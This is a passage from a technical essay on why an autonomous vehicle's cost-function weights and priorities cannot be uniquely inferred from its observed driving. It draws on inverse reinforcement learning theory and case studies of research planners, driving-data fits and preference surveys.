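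Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. After any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some rewards that were equivalent before have different optimal policies. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, provided that actions affect the next state. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for a reward and its opposite. Even after a tiny change, the distances between formerly equivalent rewards range up to 1.

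This problem can be less severe in practice, because the theorem allows any reward function, including those with arbitrarily large shaping terms. A tiny change in γ multiplied by an enormous shaping term can outweigh the rest of the reward. In car following, ruling out negative penalties keeps c between -1.41 and 1.41, so going from no discounting to d = 0.01 changes the effective weight on the gap by at most 0.014. With c = 1,000 the weight would change by 10, but that cost function would give the car an enormous reward for some combinations of gap and speed. How well a recovered reward transfers therefore depends heavily on which rewards the analyst can reasonably exclude. It also depends on what changes. Every value of c gives the same law under drag, so anyone predicting the effect of drag can ignore c.

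### When the observer's model is slightly wrong

All of these results assume that the observer has the right model of how the controller turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate also worked out which errors in that model are harmless. If the goal is to rank all policies correctly, the entropy and Boltzmann models still work when the assumed amount of randomness is wrong, since this only rescales the inferred reward, but they don't work under any other error. If the goal is only to find the optimal policy, the Boltzmann model works for any controller that tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often. The assumption that the controller always acts optimally allows no error.

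An error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, at which point the two have almost nothing in common. Small errors in the observed policy can have similar effects, but the proof of this uses rewards close to zero, under which all outcomes have nearly the same value to the controller.

For the following car, assuming the wrong discount rate distorts the inferred weights much less if the analyst also assumes a diagonal Q. Suppose the car does not discount and drives with gains of (1, 2), so that its weights on gap and closing speed are 1 and 2. An analyst who wrongly assumes d = 0.1 infers weights of 1.21 and 2.2, and one who assumes d = 0.5 infers 2.25 and 3. The errors shrink to zero as the assumed rate approaches the true one. The analyst would still have no warning of an error, because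 each set of weights reproduces the gains exactly.

### Controllers that do not discount exponentially

Weighting rewards by γᵗ ensures that the passage of time alone never reverses a preference between two plans. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what happens without this property. Their main case is hyperbolic discounting, where a reward t steps ahead counts 1/(1 + kt) times as much as one now. Behavioural research suggests that this describes people better than γᵗ does.

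In their example, with k = 1, buying a gym membership has a reward of -1, exercising at the next step has a reward of -16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. At the start, the plan is worth -1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth -16 + 30/2 = -1, so going home is better. A resolute agent sticks to the plan and exercises, a naïve agent buys the membership and then goes home, and a sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise and never buys the membership. An observer who sees an agent buy a membership and not use it could easily infer the wrong reward function.

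Skalse and Abate consider naïve and sophisticated agents that choose actions at random but favour better ones, in tasks that always end after a limited number of steps. They prove that a modified form of potential shaping again describes all the ambiguity in the reward. The observer can still choose one number per state freely, but the resulting reward no longer has a simple formula.

The naïve agent is relevant to vehicles because it is a receding-horizon controller under one of the paper's discount functions, which counts rewards fully for a fixed number of steps and ignores all later ones. One of the theorems implies that if the length of the plan changes, and the task is long enough for this to matter, there are environments in which the old behaviour does not determine the new behaviour. This result shows what can happen, but does not give a typical size for the error.

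## Beliefs, constraints and planning errors that look like cost weights

The results so far assume that the observer knows the dynamics, the length of the plan and how the controller turns a cost into actions, and that the controller's own model of the road is correct. Someone watching a vehicle from outside knows none of this for certain. A mistake about any of it distorts the inferred weights, often without making the fit worse.

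### How current vehicles choose what to do

Many automated vehicles use a motion planner that minimises a weighted sum of features. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a research planner of this kind and tests it in simulation. Its cost penalises distance from a reference path, deviation from a target speed, large steering angles, fast steering, acceleration and the predicted probability of a collision. At each step, the planner samples many random sequences of controls, simulates each one and averages the sequences, giving exponentially less weight to those with higher costs. It then applies the first control of the averaged sequence and starts again.

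Designers usually tune such weights by trial before deployment and then keep them fixed. In this system, a large language model changes them when the scenario changes or a passenger makes a request such as "I am feeling dizzy". The passenger first approves a plain-language description of the change. The language model outputs an integer for each of six weights, and the software divides each integer by their average. Raising the collision weight from 5 to 10 while the others stay at 5 therefore multiplies it by 1.71 and cuts the others by 14 per cent. A recording that spans such a change contains driving from two cost functions.

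Other planners have rules that no cost weight can override. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) describes one for pairs of single-seat vehicles that carry people side by side through buildings. A vehicle makes a move only if its body would stay clear of walls and objects for the first half second and it could then brake to a stop without contact. If no candidate move meets both conditions, the vehicle stops.

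Some vehicles have no written cost while driving. A neural network turns sensor data into a manoeuvre, a trajectory, or steering and acceleration commands. In imitation learning, engineers train the network to copy recorded drivers. In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward and the network improves by trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this approach. Training uses the reward, but the car runs only the trained network. Engineers also combine the two methods. Rawat and Rust cite a 2023 system that did so and had 38 per cent fewer safety failures than imitation alone.

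### Beliefs about risk and about the car

A planner's beliefs are the probabilities and the model of the world that its software uses. If a car weighs a collision at 100 and predicts a 1 per cent chance of one, the risk adds 1 to the cost of the manoeuvre. The risk adds the same amount for a second car that weighs a collision at 50 and predicts a 2 per cent chance. If the second car's predictions are always twice the first car's, the two drive identically.

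Adding a threshold to the cost function doesn't let an observer separate a controller's predictions from its cost weights. The planner of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, for example, adds a very large fixed penalty whenever the predicted collision probability exceeds 5 per cent. Doubling every predicted probability, halving the weight on collision probability and moving the threshold to 10 per cent would leave the cost of every manoeuvre unchanged.

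This matters most when an auditor compares road users. Suppose a car leaves more room for cyclists than for pedestrians. Its cost function may put a higher weight on harm to cyclists, or its prediction model may assign them a higher probability of swerving. Either could produce the same driving, but only the first would give cyclists' safety priority over pedestrians'.

Decision theorists know this as the problem of state-dependent utility. In the standard theory, a person ranks options by adding up p(s)u(s, x) over the states of the world s, where p is the probability of the state and u is the utility of getting outcome x in it. Only the product of p and u affects the ranking, so doubling one and halving the other in some state changes no choice. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory obtains unique probabilities by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. That assumption helps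 little here, because the harm can occur only in the state in question. For example, a car can hit a swerving cyclist only if a cyclist swerves.

Beliefs about the car itself can also pass for weights. The following car with gains (1, 2) had weights of 1 on the gap error and 2 on closing speed. Now suppose the software wrongly assumes that commands have only a fraction b of their real effect. The Riccati equation then gives

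k1 = √(q1/r), k2 = √(2k1/b + q2/r)

With b = 1/2, q1 = r = 1 and no weight on closing speed, the gains are again (1, 2). In every state, the car issues the same command as before, so it closes the gap along the same path. An observer who assumes that the software's model is accurate will wrongly infer a weight of 2 on closing speed.

In the previous section's crude driving model, with two states and two actions, behaviour gives the observer only two numbers, the probability of braking in each state. These cannot determine the nine unknowns, which are four rewards, four transition probabilities and a discount factor. Economists usually remove the transition probabilities from the unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the decision-maker's probabilities match the real frequencies. Rawat and Rust point out that inverse reinforcement learning methods that skip modelling the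 environment make the same assumption implicitly.

If the reward is known instead, behaviour can reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues (2025) took winning the game as the server's reward. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances, and they attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. Driving has no reward as obvious as winning a game of tennis.

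*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) starts from the premise that behaviour only partly identifies an agent's model of the world, and examines which actions remain possible given that uncertainty. Knowing those actions may be enough for predicting a vehicle's behaviour, but it doesn't determine the vehicle's cost weights.

Faulty information can have the same effect as a mistaken belief. During development, Morales and Ferreri found that a software queue was delivering obstacle data every few seconds instead of after every scan. The vehicles drove into cones whose positions the planner had never received. An observer who saw only the driving might have concluded that the cost function gave little weight to hitting cones.

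### Limits that hide weights or pass for them

If a following car is not allowed to brake harder than 3 m/s² but never needs to, its record is identical to that of a car without the limit. A limit that binds all the time hides the controller's preference. In Morales and Ferreri's vehicles, a speed governor capped drivers at 1.24 m/s, producing a sharp spike in the recorded speeds that they call "not a preference". A driver who likes 1.24 m/s and one who would like to go twice as fast both end up in that spike. Fitting the preferred straight-line speed to the drivers' median speeds gave 1.09 m/s, which Morales and Ferreri judged too low because of the cap, so they used 1.24 m/s instead.

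A binding limit can also look like a weight. Let the cost of delay at speed v be T/v, and let the probability of a collision be av², where a depends on the street. One car drives as fast as it can while keeping that probability below a fixed limit. Another has no limit but gives a collision weight W, and minimises T/v + Wav². On any single street, some value of W makes the second car drive at exactly the first car's speed.

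On a street where a is four times as large, the car with the limit slows to 50 per cent of its original speed, and the car with the fixed weight to 63 per cent. An analyst who fits W to the car with the limit separately on each street will find that W doubles on the riskier street, although that car has no such weight. No single W fits the car's records from both streets. This does not establish that the car has a limit, because a planner that raises its collision weight in risky scenarios could drive the same way.

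Fitting cost weights to the driving of Morales and Ferreri's own planner could lead to this mistake. The planner's cost has no term for distance from obstacles, but its braking rule slows it wherever it has little room to stop. As a result, it averages about 0.87 m/s among cones, slightly slower than the human drivers. Someone who included a term for distance from obstacles in the fit would probably find a positive weight on it.

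### Short plans and imperfect solvers

The following car's weights also look different if the analyst is wrong about how far ahead it plans. Suppose the plain car, with true weights of 1 and 2, replans continually over a short horizon with no penalty on the final state. An analyst who assumes an unlimited horizon and a diagonal Q gets these results:

| Length of plan | Gains | Inferred weight on gap | Inferred weight on closing speed |
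|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 s | (0.34, 1.41) | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 s | (0.11, 0.89) | 0.01 | 0.6 |

With a half-second plan, the car appears indifferent to its following distance, although its cost function is the same in every row.

A short plan can also produce late, hard braking. At 30 m/s, a three-second plan covers 90 metres. If the car approaches a stationary queue, the plan doesn't include the queue until it is 90 metres away, and stopping in time then requires braking at 5 m/s². An observer could easily mistake this for a low weight on comfort, or on the risk to the people in the queue.

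Planners that average random samples introduce another distortion. Take a single control u with cost w(u - a)², so that the best choice is a. Let the samples follow a normal distribution with variance σ² around the previous plan u0, and let the planner weight each one by exp(-cost/β), where β is a fixed setting. With many samples, the average is exactly the control that minimises

w(u - a)² + (β/2σ²)(u - u0)²

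The second term comes entirely from the solver. It acts as a penalty on changing the plan, so an observer would read it as a weight on smoothness. Because of this term, doubling every weight makes the planner depart more readily from its previous plan, whereas it would make no difference to an exact optimiser.

Planners also consider only some manoeuvres. Morales and Ferreri's candidates are simple arcs, which don't include slowing down and then moving in behind the partner. A vehicle limited to these arcs never makes that move, and an observer could mistake its absence for the effect of a cost that discourages it.

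### Preferences and an unknown planner

An observer who knows what kind of error to look for can correct for each of these errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who lacks that knowledge. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it includes all of an agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy perfectly and wants to split it into a planner and a reward.

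Every reward fits, because for any reward and any policy there is a planner that turns the one into the other. A car that brakes when it gets too close could have any of these combinations:

| How the planner uses the reward | Reward |
|---|---|
| chooses the best plan | positive for keeping a safe distance |
| ignores it and always follows this policy | zero for everything |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the car does, 0 for anything else |
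| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | -1 for whatever the car does, 0 for anything else |
| chooses the worst plan | negative for keeping a safe distance |

Observing the controller under different dynamics reduced the earlier ambiguities. It may not help here, because all five explanations can fit the controller's behaviour in any number of environments. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on the inferred reward, because for any policy they choose, there is a reward compatible with the behaviour under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

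Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for the simplest explanation does not justify dismissing all but the first row as contrived, as most people would. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running a planner on a reward produces the policy, so no planner-reward pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows need only the policy and a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes only a few instructions, so the first and last rows are about equally simple, although their rewards are opposites.

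These proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the contrived ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would be misleading as well as useless. Their evidence is that a full account of human bias would need many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", assumptions about the reward or the planner that behaviour alone cannot supply.

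### Replies to the argument

Physics succeeds despite a similar ambiguity, so one could object that the argument is too strong. A physicist could split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in absurd ways, for example by putting everything into the initial conditions. But the absurd splits still predict the same events, so a physicist who only wants predictions loses little by choosing one of them. An auditor wants to know the reward itself, and therefore needs to know which of two explanations with opposite rewards is correct.

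The conjecture about complexity looks weaker for vehicles than for people, because a planner with six weights may take far less code than a model of human bias. But preferring simpler explanations still doesn't identify the true planner and cost. If those are short, the policy they generate is simple too, and the contrived explanations built from that policy are about as simple as the true one.

It helps that an engineered planner's design is a matter of fact. If an auditor can establish from engineering documents that a car minimises a cost over a five-second plan, that fact takes the place of a normative assumption and, unlike a judgement about human rationality, it can be checked.

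Other replies supply the missing information through data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the impossibility result and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known. A model can then learn how an agent's behaviour relates to its rewards, including any systematic mistakes. The method must assume that this relationship carries over to tasks with unknown rewards. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) also tries to learn the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early version promising. That version started from a planner that is rational apart from random noise and adapted it to fit systematically irrational behaviour, so it relied on the true planner being fairly close to rational.

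If the observer knows the bias, it can even help them infer the rewards. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards beyond it, so the observer can't tell from this choice which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one that is.

Experiments can separate some beliefs from preferences. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies people with confirmation bias, who give too much weight to evidence that supports what they already think. It proves that a block of trials with zero reward makes it possible to tell the bias from the preference. The method works for biases that depend on beliefs, but it can fail for distortions that stay fixed regardless of beliefs.

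An analyst with no further information can still choose among the rewards by rule. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, recommend using the average of the consistent rewards within a bounded set. They assume that the analyst knows how the expert turns rewards into actions. Even with that knowledge, treating all rewards between -1 and 1 as equally likely favours policies that are optimal for a larger share of those rewards. Their method corrects for this and gives a sensible compromise, but it cannot show that the expert has that reward.

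### Fitting weights to recorded driving

Morales and Ferreri's study is an example of a careful fit. Ten pairs of people held conversations while driving through an office corridor, for 409 minutes in total. The cost has eight terms, including the distance between the vehicles, their alignment, speed, acceleration and position in the lane. Morales and Ferreri took 900 moments from the recordings. For each one, they generated the moves the planner could have chosen and treated the move closest to what the driver did over the next three seconds as the driver's choice. They then looked for the weights that made these choices most probable, assuming that the probability of a move falls exponentially with its cost.

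To test the fit, they left out one pair of drivers at a time and predicted that pair's choices from the others. On a scale where 1 is the top rank and 0.5 is chance, the driver's actual choice ranked at 0.898 on average. This is good evidence that the model captures something the drivers have in common, but weaker evidence for the particular weights. On the full sample, the typical probability of the driver's choice is about 0.8 per cent by chance, 2.3 per cent with equal weights and 3.5 per cent with the fitted weights. Measured by log-likelihood, equal weights achieve 69 per cent of the fitted weights' improvement over chance, so most of the improvement comes from the choice of features. Equal weights and chance are the only alternatives they report, so other weights might fit about as well.

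Correlated features make this likely. Suppose two features vary equally among the available moves and have a correlation of 0.95. Under the exponential choice rule, the standard error of the difference between their weights is then 6.2 times that of their sum, so the data determine the combined weight much more precisely than how it divides between the two features. If the features are perfectly correlated, the small penalty on large weights that such fits usually include will split the total equally. This equal split looks like a finding about the driver, although the fitting method produced it.

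Morales and Ferreri also had overlapping features. They gave zero weight to how far one vehicle is ahead of the other, because the distance and angle between the vehicles already determine that offset. The zero weight reflects their choice of how to describe the formation, so it isn't evidence that the drivers were indifferent to the offset.

The fitted model also assumes one preferred distance, adjusted for nearby objects, but every pair of drivers alternated between a close diagonal formation and a wider side-by-side one, with lateral separations of about 0.65 and 1.41 metres respectively. The planner settled between the two, at about 1.16 metres. It rode in conversational formation 60 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on conditions, compared with 34 to 56 per cent for the drivers. It matched the drivers' speeds, but its spacing fell outside their normal variation in all eight comparisons.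 This mismatch is not a clean test of the fitted weights, because the researchers had changed several of them before running the planner. They did so because a fit to single moments misses problems that build up over time, such as spinning in place.

Studies of road traffic use far more data, but their weights can be harder to interpret. In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) use highway recordings from Germany, China and the USA to describe a country's driving culture with 12 weights. A neural network learns 12 features from one country's data, and the value of an action is the weighted sum of these features. For a second country, the method keeps the features and refits only the weights. When adapted with 1.33 per cent of the Chinese data, the German model reproduced the distribution of times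 to collision with an error of 1.8 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds without adaptation.

That result is useful for prediction, but the 12 numbers are not a list of priorities. The method sets every weight to 1 for the first country, so only the sum of the features affects the value there, and that country's data cannot determine how the sum divides into 12 parts. A different division would give the second country different weights. The paper does not report whether other weights fit as well. Differences in traffic may also be mistaken for differences in culture, because drivers in a traffic jam go slowly whatever the local culture. Speeds mostly lay between 15 and 45 m/s in Germany but below 25 m/s in the other two countries.

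The largest fitted models are of route choice. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. This is evidence that the recommendations got better, whether or not other parameter values would fit the trips equally well.

### Fitted costs for policies that optimise nothing

An analyst can fit a cost to a neural network that copies human drivers, even though the network does not minimise one. A perfect fit always exists because, as Rawat and Rust note, the logarithm of each action's probability can serve as its reward. The fit is informative only if the cost uses only a few features and still predicts well.

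Even then, the inferred cost weights may not match those of any driver. Suppose half the drivers in the training data have weights of 1 and 2 on gap and closing speed, which give gains of (1, 2), and the other half have weights of 1 and 7, which give gains of (1, 3). If both groups meet the same situations, a network that minimises its squared error will learn the average law, u = -x1 - 2.5x2. The cost that fits this law has weights of 1 and 4.25, which no driver had and the network does not contain.

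Reinforcement learning trains a network on a reward, but the network may be far from optimal for that reward, and the reward may poorly describe the trade-offs that people make. Rawat and Rust cite a study of racing in which agents trained to minimise lap times matched human speeds but controlled the car quite differently. Full access to such a network would not settle which cost function to attribute to it either. Steven Byrnes raised the same problem about people in an online exchange with Armstrong, asking whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without a rule for inferring preferences from it.

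The difference between a fitted cost and a real one appears when conditions change. Under the heavy load from the earlier example, a planner that minimised the cost with weights 1 and 4.25, and whose model included the load, would raise its second gain from 2.5 to 2.87. A network trained only on unloaded cars, with no input for load, would keep using 2.5. A fitted law would therefore predict this network's behaviour exactly, while the fitted cost would wrongly predict an increase in the gain, unlike in the opening section, where an inferred cost predicted the planner's new behaviour much better than a fitted law did.

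## What observed driving can show about a vehicle's priorities

An auditor who wants to read a vehicle's priorities off its driving relies on an argument like this:

1. The vehicle's priorities are the weights in its cost function.
2. Those weights determine how it drives.
3. The auditor can observe how it drives.
4. Therefore the auditor can work out its priorities.

Inferring a vehicle's priorities from its driving assumes that the priorities are weights in a cost function, that the weights determine the driving, and that an auditor can observe the driving. Each assumption is true of some vehicles under some conditions. If a planner only minimises a weighted sum, its priorities are the weights. If hard rules can override the cost, the weights capture only some of the priorities, and a neural network may have no cost function while it drives. The same weights can also produce different driving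 if the dynamics, predictions, planning horizon or solver change. Finally, the auditor observes only a sample of the driving, most of it uneventful.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow without a further premise, that no other weights would have produced the same driving in the same conditions. Different weights can produce the same driving, just as different pairs of numbers can have the same sum. The free cross term in car following, the separate channels for distance and lane position, and potential shaping are all counterexamples to that premise.

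The true set of weights is among those that fit the observed driving, so the auditor can determine any quantity that has the same value in all of them. For the acceleration-controlled car, this includes the ratio of the gap weight to the acceleration weight. It often doesn't include how the car trades one person's safety against another's, which is what most audits are meant to determine.

### When the tyres run out of grip

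Suppose a queue has stopped ahead of a car while a cyclist wobbles at the edge of its lane. The car's control law calls for one unit of braking, to stop behind the queue, and one unit of steering, to move away from the cyclist. Because braking and steering are separate channels, ordinary driving does not determine their relative weight r1/r2 in the cost function.

The tyres have to supply both forces from the same grip. Treat the two controls as a vector, and let the longest vector the tyres can supply have length one. The command (1, 1) has length 1.41, so the car must give up some braking, some steering or some of each. By the completed-square identity, applied at this one instant, falling short adds

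r1(u1 - 1)² + r2(u2 - 1)²

to the cost. The best controls within the grip limit are u1 = r1/(r1 + μ) and u2 = r2/(r2 + μ), where μ is the number that makes the length of the vector equal to the available grip. The pairs in the table give the braking and the steering that each car delivers:

| Weight on braking : steering | Grip of 1.41 or more | Grip of 1.3 | Grip of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | (1, 1) | (0.92, 0.92) | (0.71, 0.71) |
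| 9 : 1 | (1, 1) | (0.98, 0.85) | (0.89, 0.46) |
| 1 : 9 | (1, 1) | (0.85, 0.98) | (0.46, 0.89) |

The three cars are indistinguishable when they have enough grip. When the grip is only one, the car with weights of 9 to 1 delivers 89 per cent of the braking but less than half of the steering, which favours the people in the queue over the cyclist. The car with weights of 1 to 9 does the reverse.

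Routine tests could easily miss this difference. An emergency stop in a straight line uses only braking, and a lane-keeping test uses mainly steering. All three cars would perform identically in both, even at the limit of grip, because neither test requires a trade-off between braking and steering.

An auditor with a good recording of the emergency could solve for the ratio:

r1/r2 = u1(1 - u2) / (u2(1 - u1))

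The estimate is sensitive to measurement error. For the car with weights of 9 to 1, an error of 0.025 in the measured braking moves the estimate to about 7 or 12. The formula also assumes that the car resolves the conflict by minimising its cost. Software that scales down any excessive command proportionally would deliver (0.71, 0.71) whatever its weights, and the auditor would wrongly report that it weighs braking and steering equally.

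The calculation covers a single instant. A planner that looks ahead would also account for how a shortfall now changes what is needed a moment later, so its controls would differ somewhat from those in the table, but they would still depend on r1/r2.

### A planner whose weights are public

Manufacturers rarely publish their cost functions, so it is hard to check what an outsider could have inferred. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), however, provides the equations and code for a research planner from the Technical University of Munich.

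At each step the planner samples many possible trajectories. For each trajectory it calculates a risk for every road user, defined as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends on the speeds and masses involved, the angle of impact and whether the person is inside a vehicle. Three costs then compare the trajectories:

- The Bayes cost is the average risk over all road users.
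- The equality cost is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The maximin cost depends on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.

Another term, for responsibility, reduces the weight on risks to people who break traffic rules. The simulations omit this term because the other road users follow fixed paths and cannot react to the car.

The 2022 paper gave the principles equal weights as a placeholder. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a dissertation, replaced them with the average answers of 247 people to an online survey, in which young German men were over-represented. The Bayes cost got a weight of 0.53, equality 0.12 and maximin 0.35. Geisslinger then ran this planner and several alternatives through 2,000 simulated scenarios, many of them deliberately dangerous, and added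 up the harm from every collision:

| Planner | Harm to own vehicle | Harm to others | Of which pedestrians, cyclists and similar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Selfish (own risk only) | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
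| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

An outsider could tell from these figures that a planner with no risk term differs from one with survey weights. The selfish planner is harder to distinguish from the one with survey weights because their total harm is almost the same, although the selfish planner did more than twice as much harm to vulnerable road users. That comparison may rest on very few collisions. Each collision scores at most 1, so a harm of 3.41 could come from as few as four collisions and a harm of 1.50 from as few as two.

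The outsider could not recover the weights, such as maximin's 0.35, from these figures, because the Bayes cost alone produces almost the same harm in every column as the mixture of three principles. The outsider would also misjudge the maximin planner's aims if they relied on its results. Its rule comes from the idea of protecting whoever stands to lose most, but it harmed vulnerable road users more than the selfish planner did. One likely reason is that it ignores probabilities, so it may avoid a very unlikely severe injury by accepting a much more likely one that is slightly less severe.

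Watching individual manoeuvres would usually reveal little about a vehicle's priorities. Geisslinger reports that the difference between the selfish and the ethical planner is hardly noticeable in any single scenario. In some scenarios, however, the trajectories preferred by the Bayes, equality and maximin principles lie more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. A recording of one of these would be far more informative than hours of ordinary traffic.

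The planner also shows that a vehicle's priorities are not the same as its weights. It has no weight for cyclists or pedestrians, but gives them extra protection because its harm model predicts that a collision would injure them more badly. Someone who knew all the weights but not the harm model could not work out how much protection a cyclist gets. Even the figure of 0.35 is hard to interpret alone, because the maximin cost includes an experimentally chosen adjustment that brings it into the same range as the other costs.

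Here too, a limit can have the same effect as a weight. In one of Geisslinger's examples, the car overtakes a slow scooter on a road with heavy oncoming traffic. When he adds a maximum acceptable risk of one in ten million, the car stays behind the scooter, even though its weights are unchanged. Across the 2,000 scenarios, a looser limit of one in 100,000 cut the total harm from 15.21 to 12.00.

### How much nine clear answers reveal

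Geisslinger's survey also solves an inverse problem, under much better conditions than an auditor on the road would have. Each of its nine questions offers two options, and each option states the probability and severity of harm to each of two people. The analysis assumes that the respondent prefers the option with the lower weighted cost, so every answer rules out part of the range of possible weights.

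Take a respondent whose true weights are exactly those of the planner, 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35, and who answers every question accordingly. Working through the nine inequalities shows which other weights would have led to the same answers:

| Principle | True weight | Range that fits all nine answers | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.53 | 0.50 to 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Equality | 0.12 | 0 to 0.17 | 0.07 |
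| Maximin | 0.35 | 0.17 to 0.50 | 0.30 |

If several sets of weights fit perfectly, the survey reports the centre of the region they form, as shown in the last column. It would report that this respondent cares only slightly more than half as much about equality as they really do, even though they made no mistakes.

More questions would shrink the region. But the survey stated the probabilities, had no measurement noise and assumed that the respondent used the same three principles as the analyst. That last assumption is doubtful for some real respondents. The model could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6 per cent of respondents, whereas random answers would pass the same check only about 7 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the model describes many people reasonably well, but no weighting of the three principles can explain the answers of the remaining fifth.

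### Explaining a manoeuvre with learnt rewards

Some researchers want to infer weights from a single manoeuvre and use them to explain it. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) describes a system that could explain, for instance, that a green car slowed down because a red car was overtaking and the green car's driver puts safety first.

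The system starts with five measures of how well a manoeuvre turned out: lane changes, distance to the vehicle in front, high final speed, low final speed and the absence of a collision. It simulates other actions the driver could have taken and scores each by how closely its outcome resembles the real one. A linear regression then finds the weights on the five measures that best reproduce these scores. Howard and colleagues call the result a reward profile.

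To find causes, the system uses the profile to plan for the green car twice, once in the recorded scene and once in a copy where the red car never overtook. If the two plans differ by more than a threshold, it concludes that the overtaking influenced the green car.

The regression is fitted to a score for how closely an action resembles the recorded one. This score is a softer version of the previous section's reward, which gives 1 for whatever the car does and 0 for anything else. The score alone doesn't explain the action. The five measures make an explanation possible, but only in terms of reasons on the list. Suppose a driver slows from 20 to 15 m/s behind a lorry because the speed limit has dropped. The only speed limit in the measures is a fixed 31.3 m/s, so none of them reflects the change. Slowing down also increases the distance to the lorry, so the profile may give distance a large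 weight, in which case the slowing would be wrongly attributed to the driver wanting more room.

Howard and colleagues warn that if the right measures are missing, others may act as proxies for them. In one of their scenes, the planned actions had a vehicle veering off the road, probably in part because no measure rewarded staying in a lane.

Howard and colleagues ran their main test on 115 scenes from recordings of German motorways. They counted two vehicles close together in one lane as influencing each other, and vehicles elsewhere as independent. The system's best F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.768. Its precision was much better than that of an earlier version that calculated reward differently, and the team concludes that the regression captures priorities effectively.

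The test supports a narrower claim because it checks only which vehicles influence each other. It doesn't compare the learned reward profiles with the drivers' true weights, which nobody knows for the recorded drivers. Another version of the group's earlier method scored higher without learning any reward profile, so finding the right influences doesn't show that the weights are right.

### The auditor's list of features

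The choice of features can decide the verdict even when the data are perfect. Suppose a car has to swerve around cyclists, and it always passes them at 10 m/s. Going slower costs time. Going faster increases the harm to the cyclist in a collision and also the sideways acceleration that passengers feel, and both increase with the square of the speed. The car minimises

T/v + (a + b)v²

where T is the price of delay, a is the weight on harm to the cyclist and b is the weight on passenger comfort. Only the sum a + b affects its speed.

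An auditor who lists delay and harm to cyclists as the relevant features will fit the data perfectly and report that the car slows down for the cyclist's sake. Another auditor, who lists delay and passenger comfort, will get an equally perfect fit and report that the cyclist has no weight at all. Three cars that behave identically around cyclists show how much this could matter:

| What the car weighs besides delay | Speed past a cyclist | Speed past a traffic cone of the same width |
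|---|---|---|
| only passenger comfort | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| comfort and the cyclist equally | 10 m/s | 12.6 m/s |
| only the cyclist | 10 m/s | as fast as allowed |

The same problem affects studies that ask people for their priorities. For *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues had 89 Dutch university students choose between possible actions of an automated vehicle in 24 scenarios. They fitted weights to six attributes of the outcome, such as physical harm, legality and moral responsibility. The weights predicted 63.8 per cent of the choices held back from the fit.

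The researchers had started with a longer list of attributes. They kept the five that participants in earlier studies had ranked as most relevant and added environmental harm. Delay was on the longer list but not among the final six, so the resulting function cannot represent a trade-off between safety and delay. Its absence does not show that the students didn't care about arriving on time.

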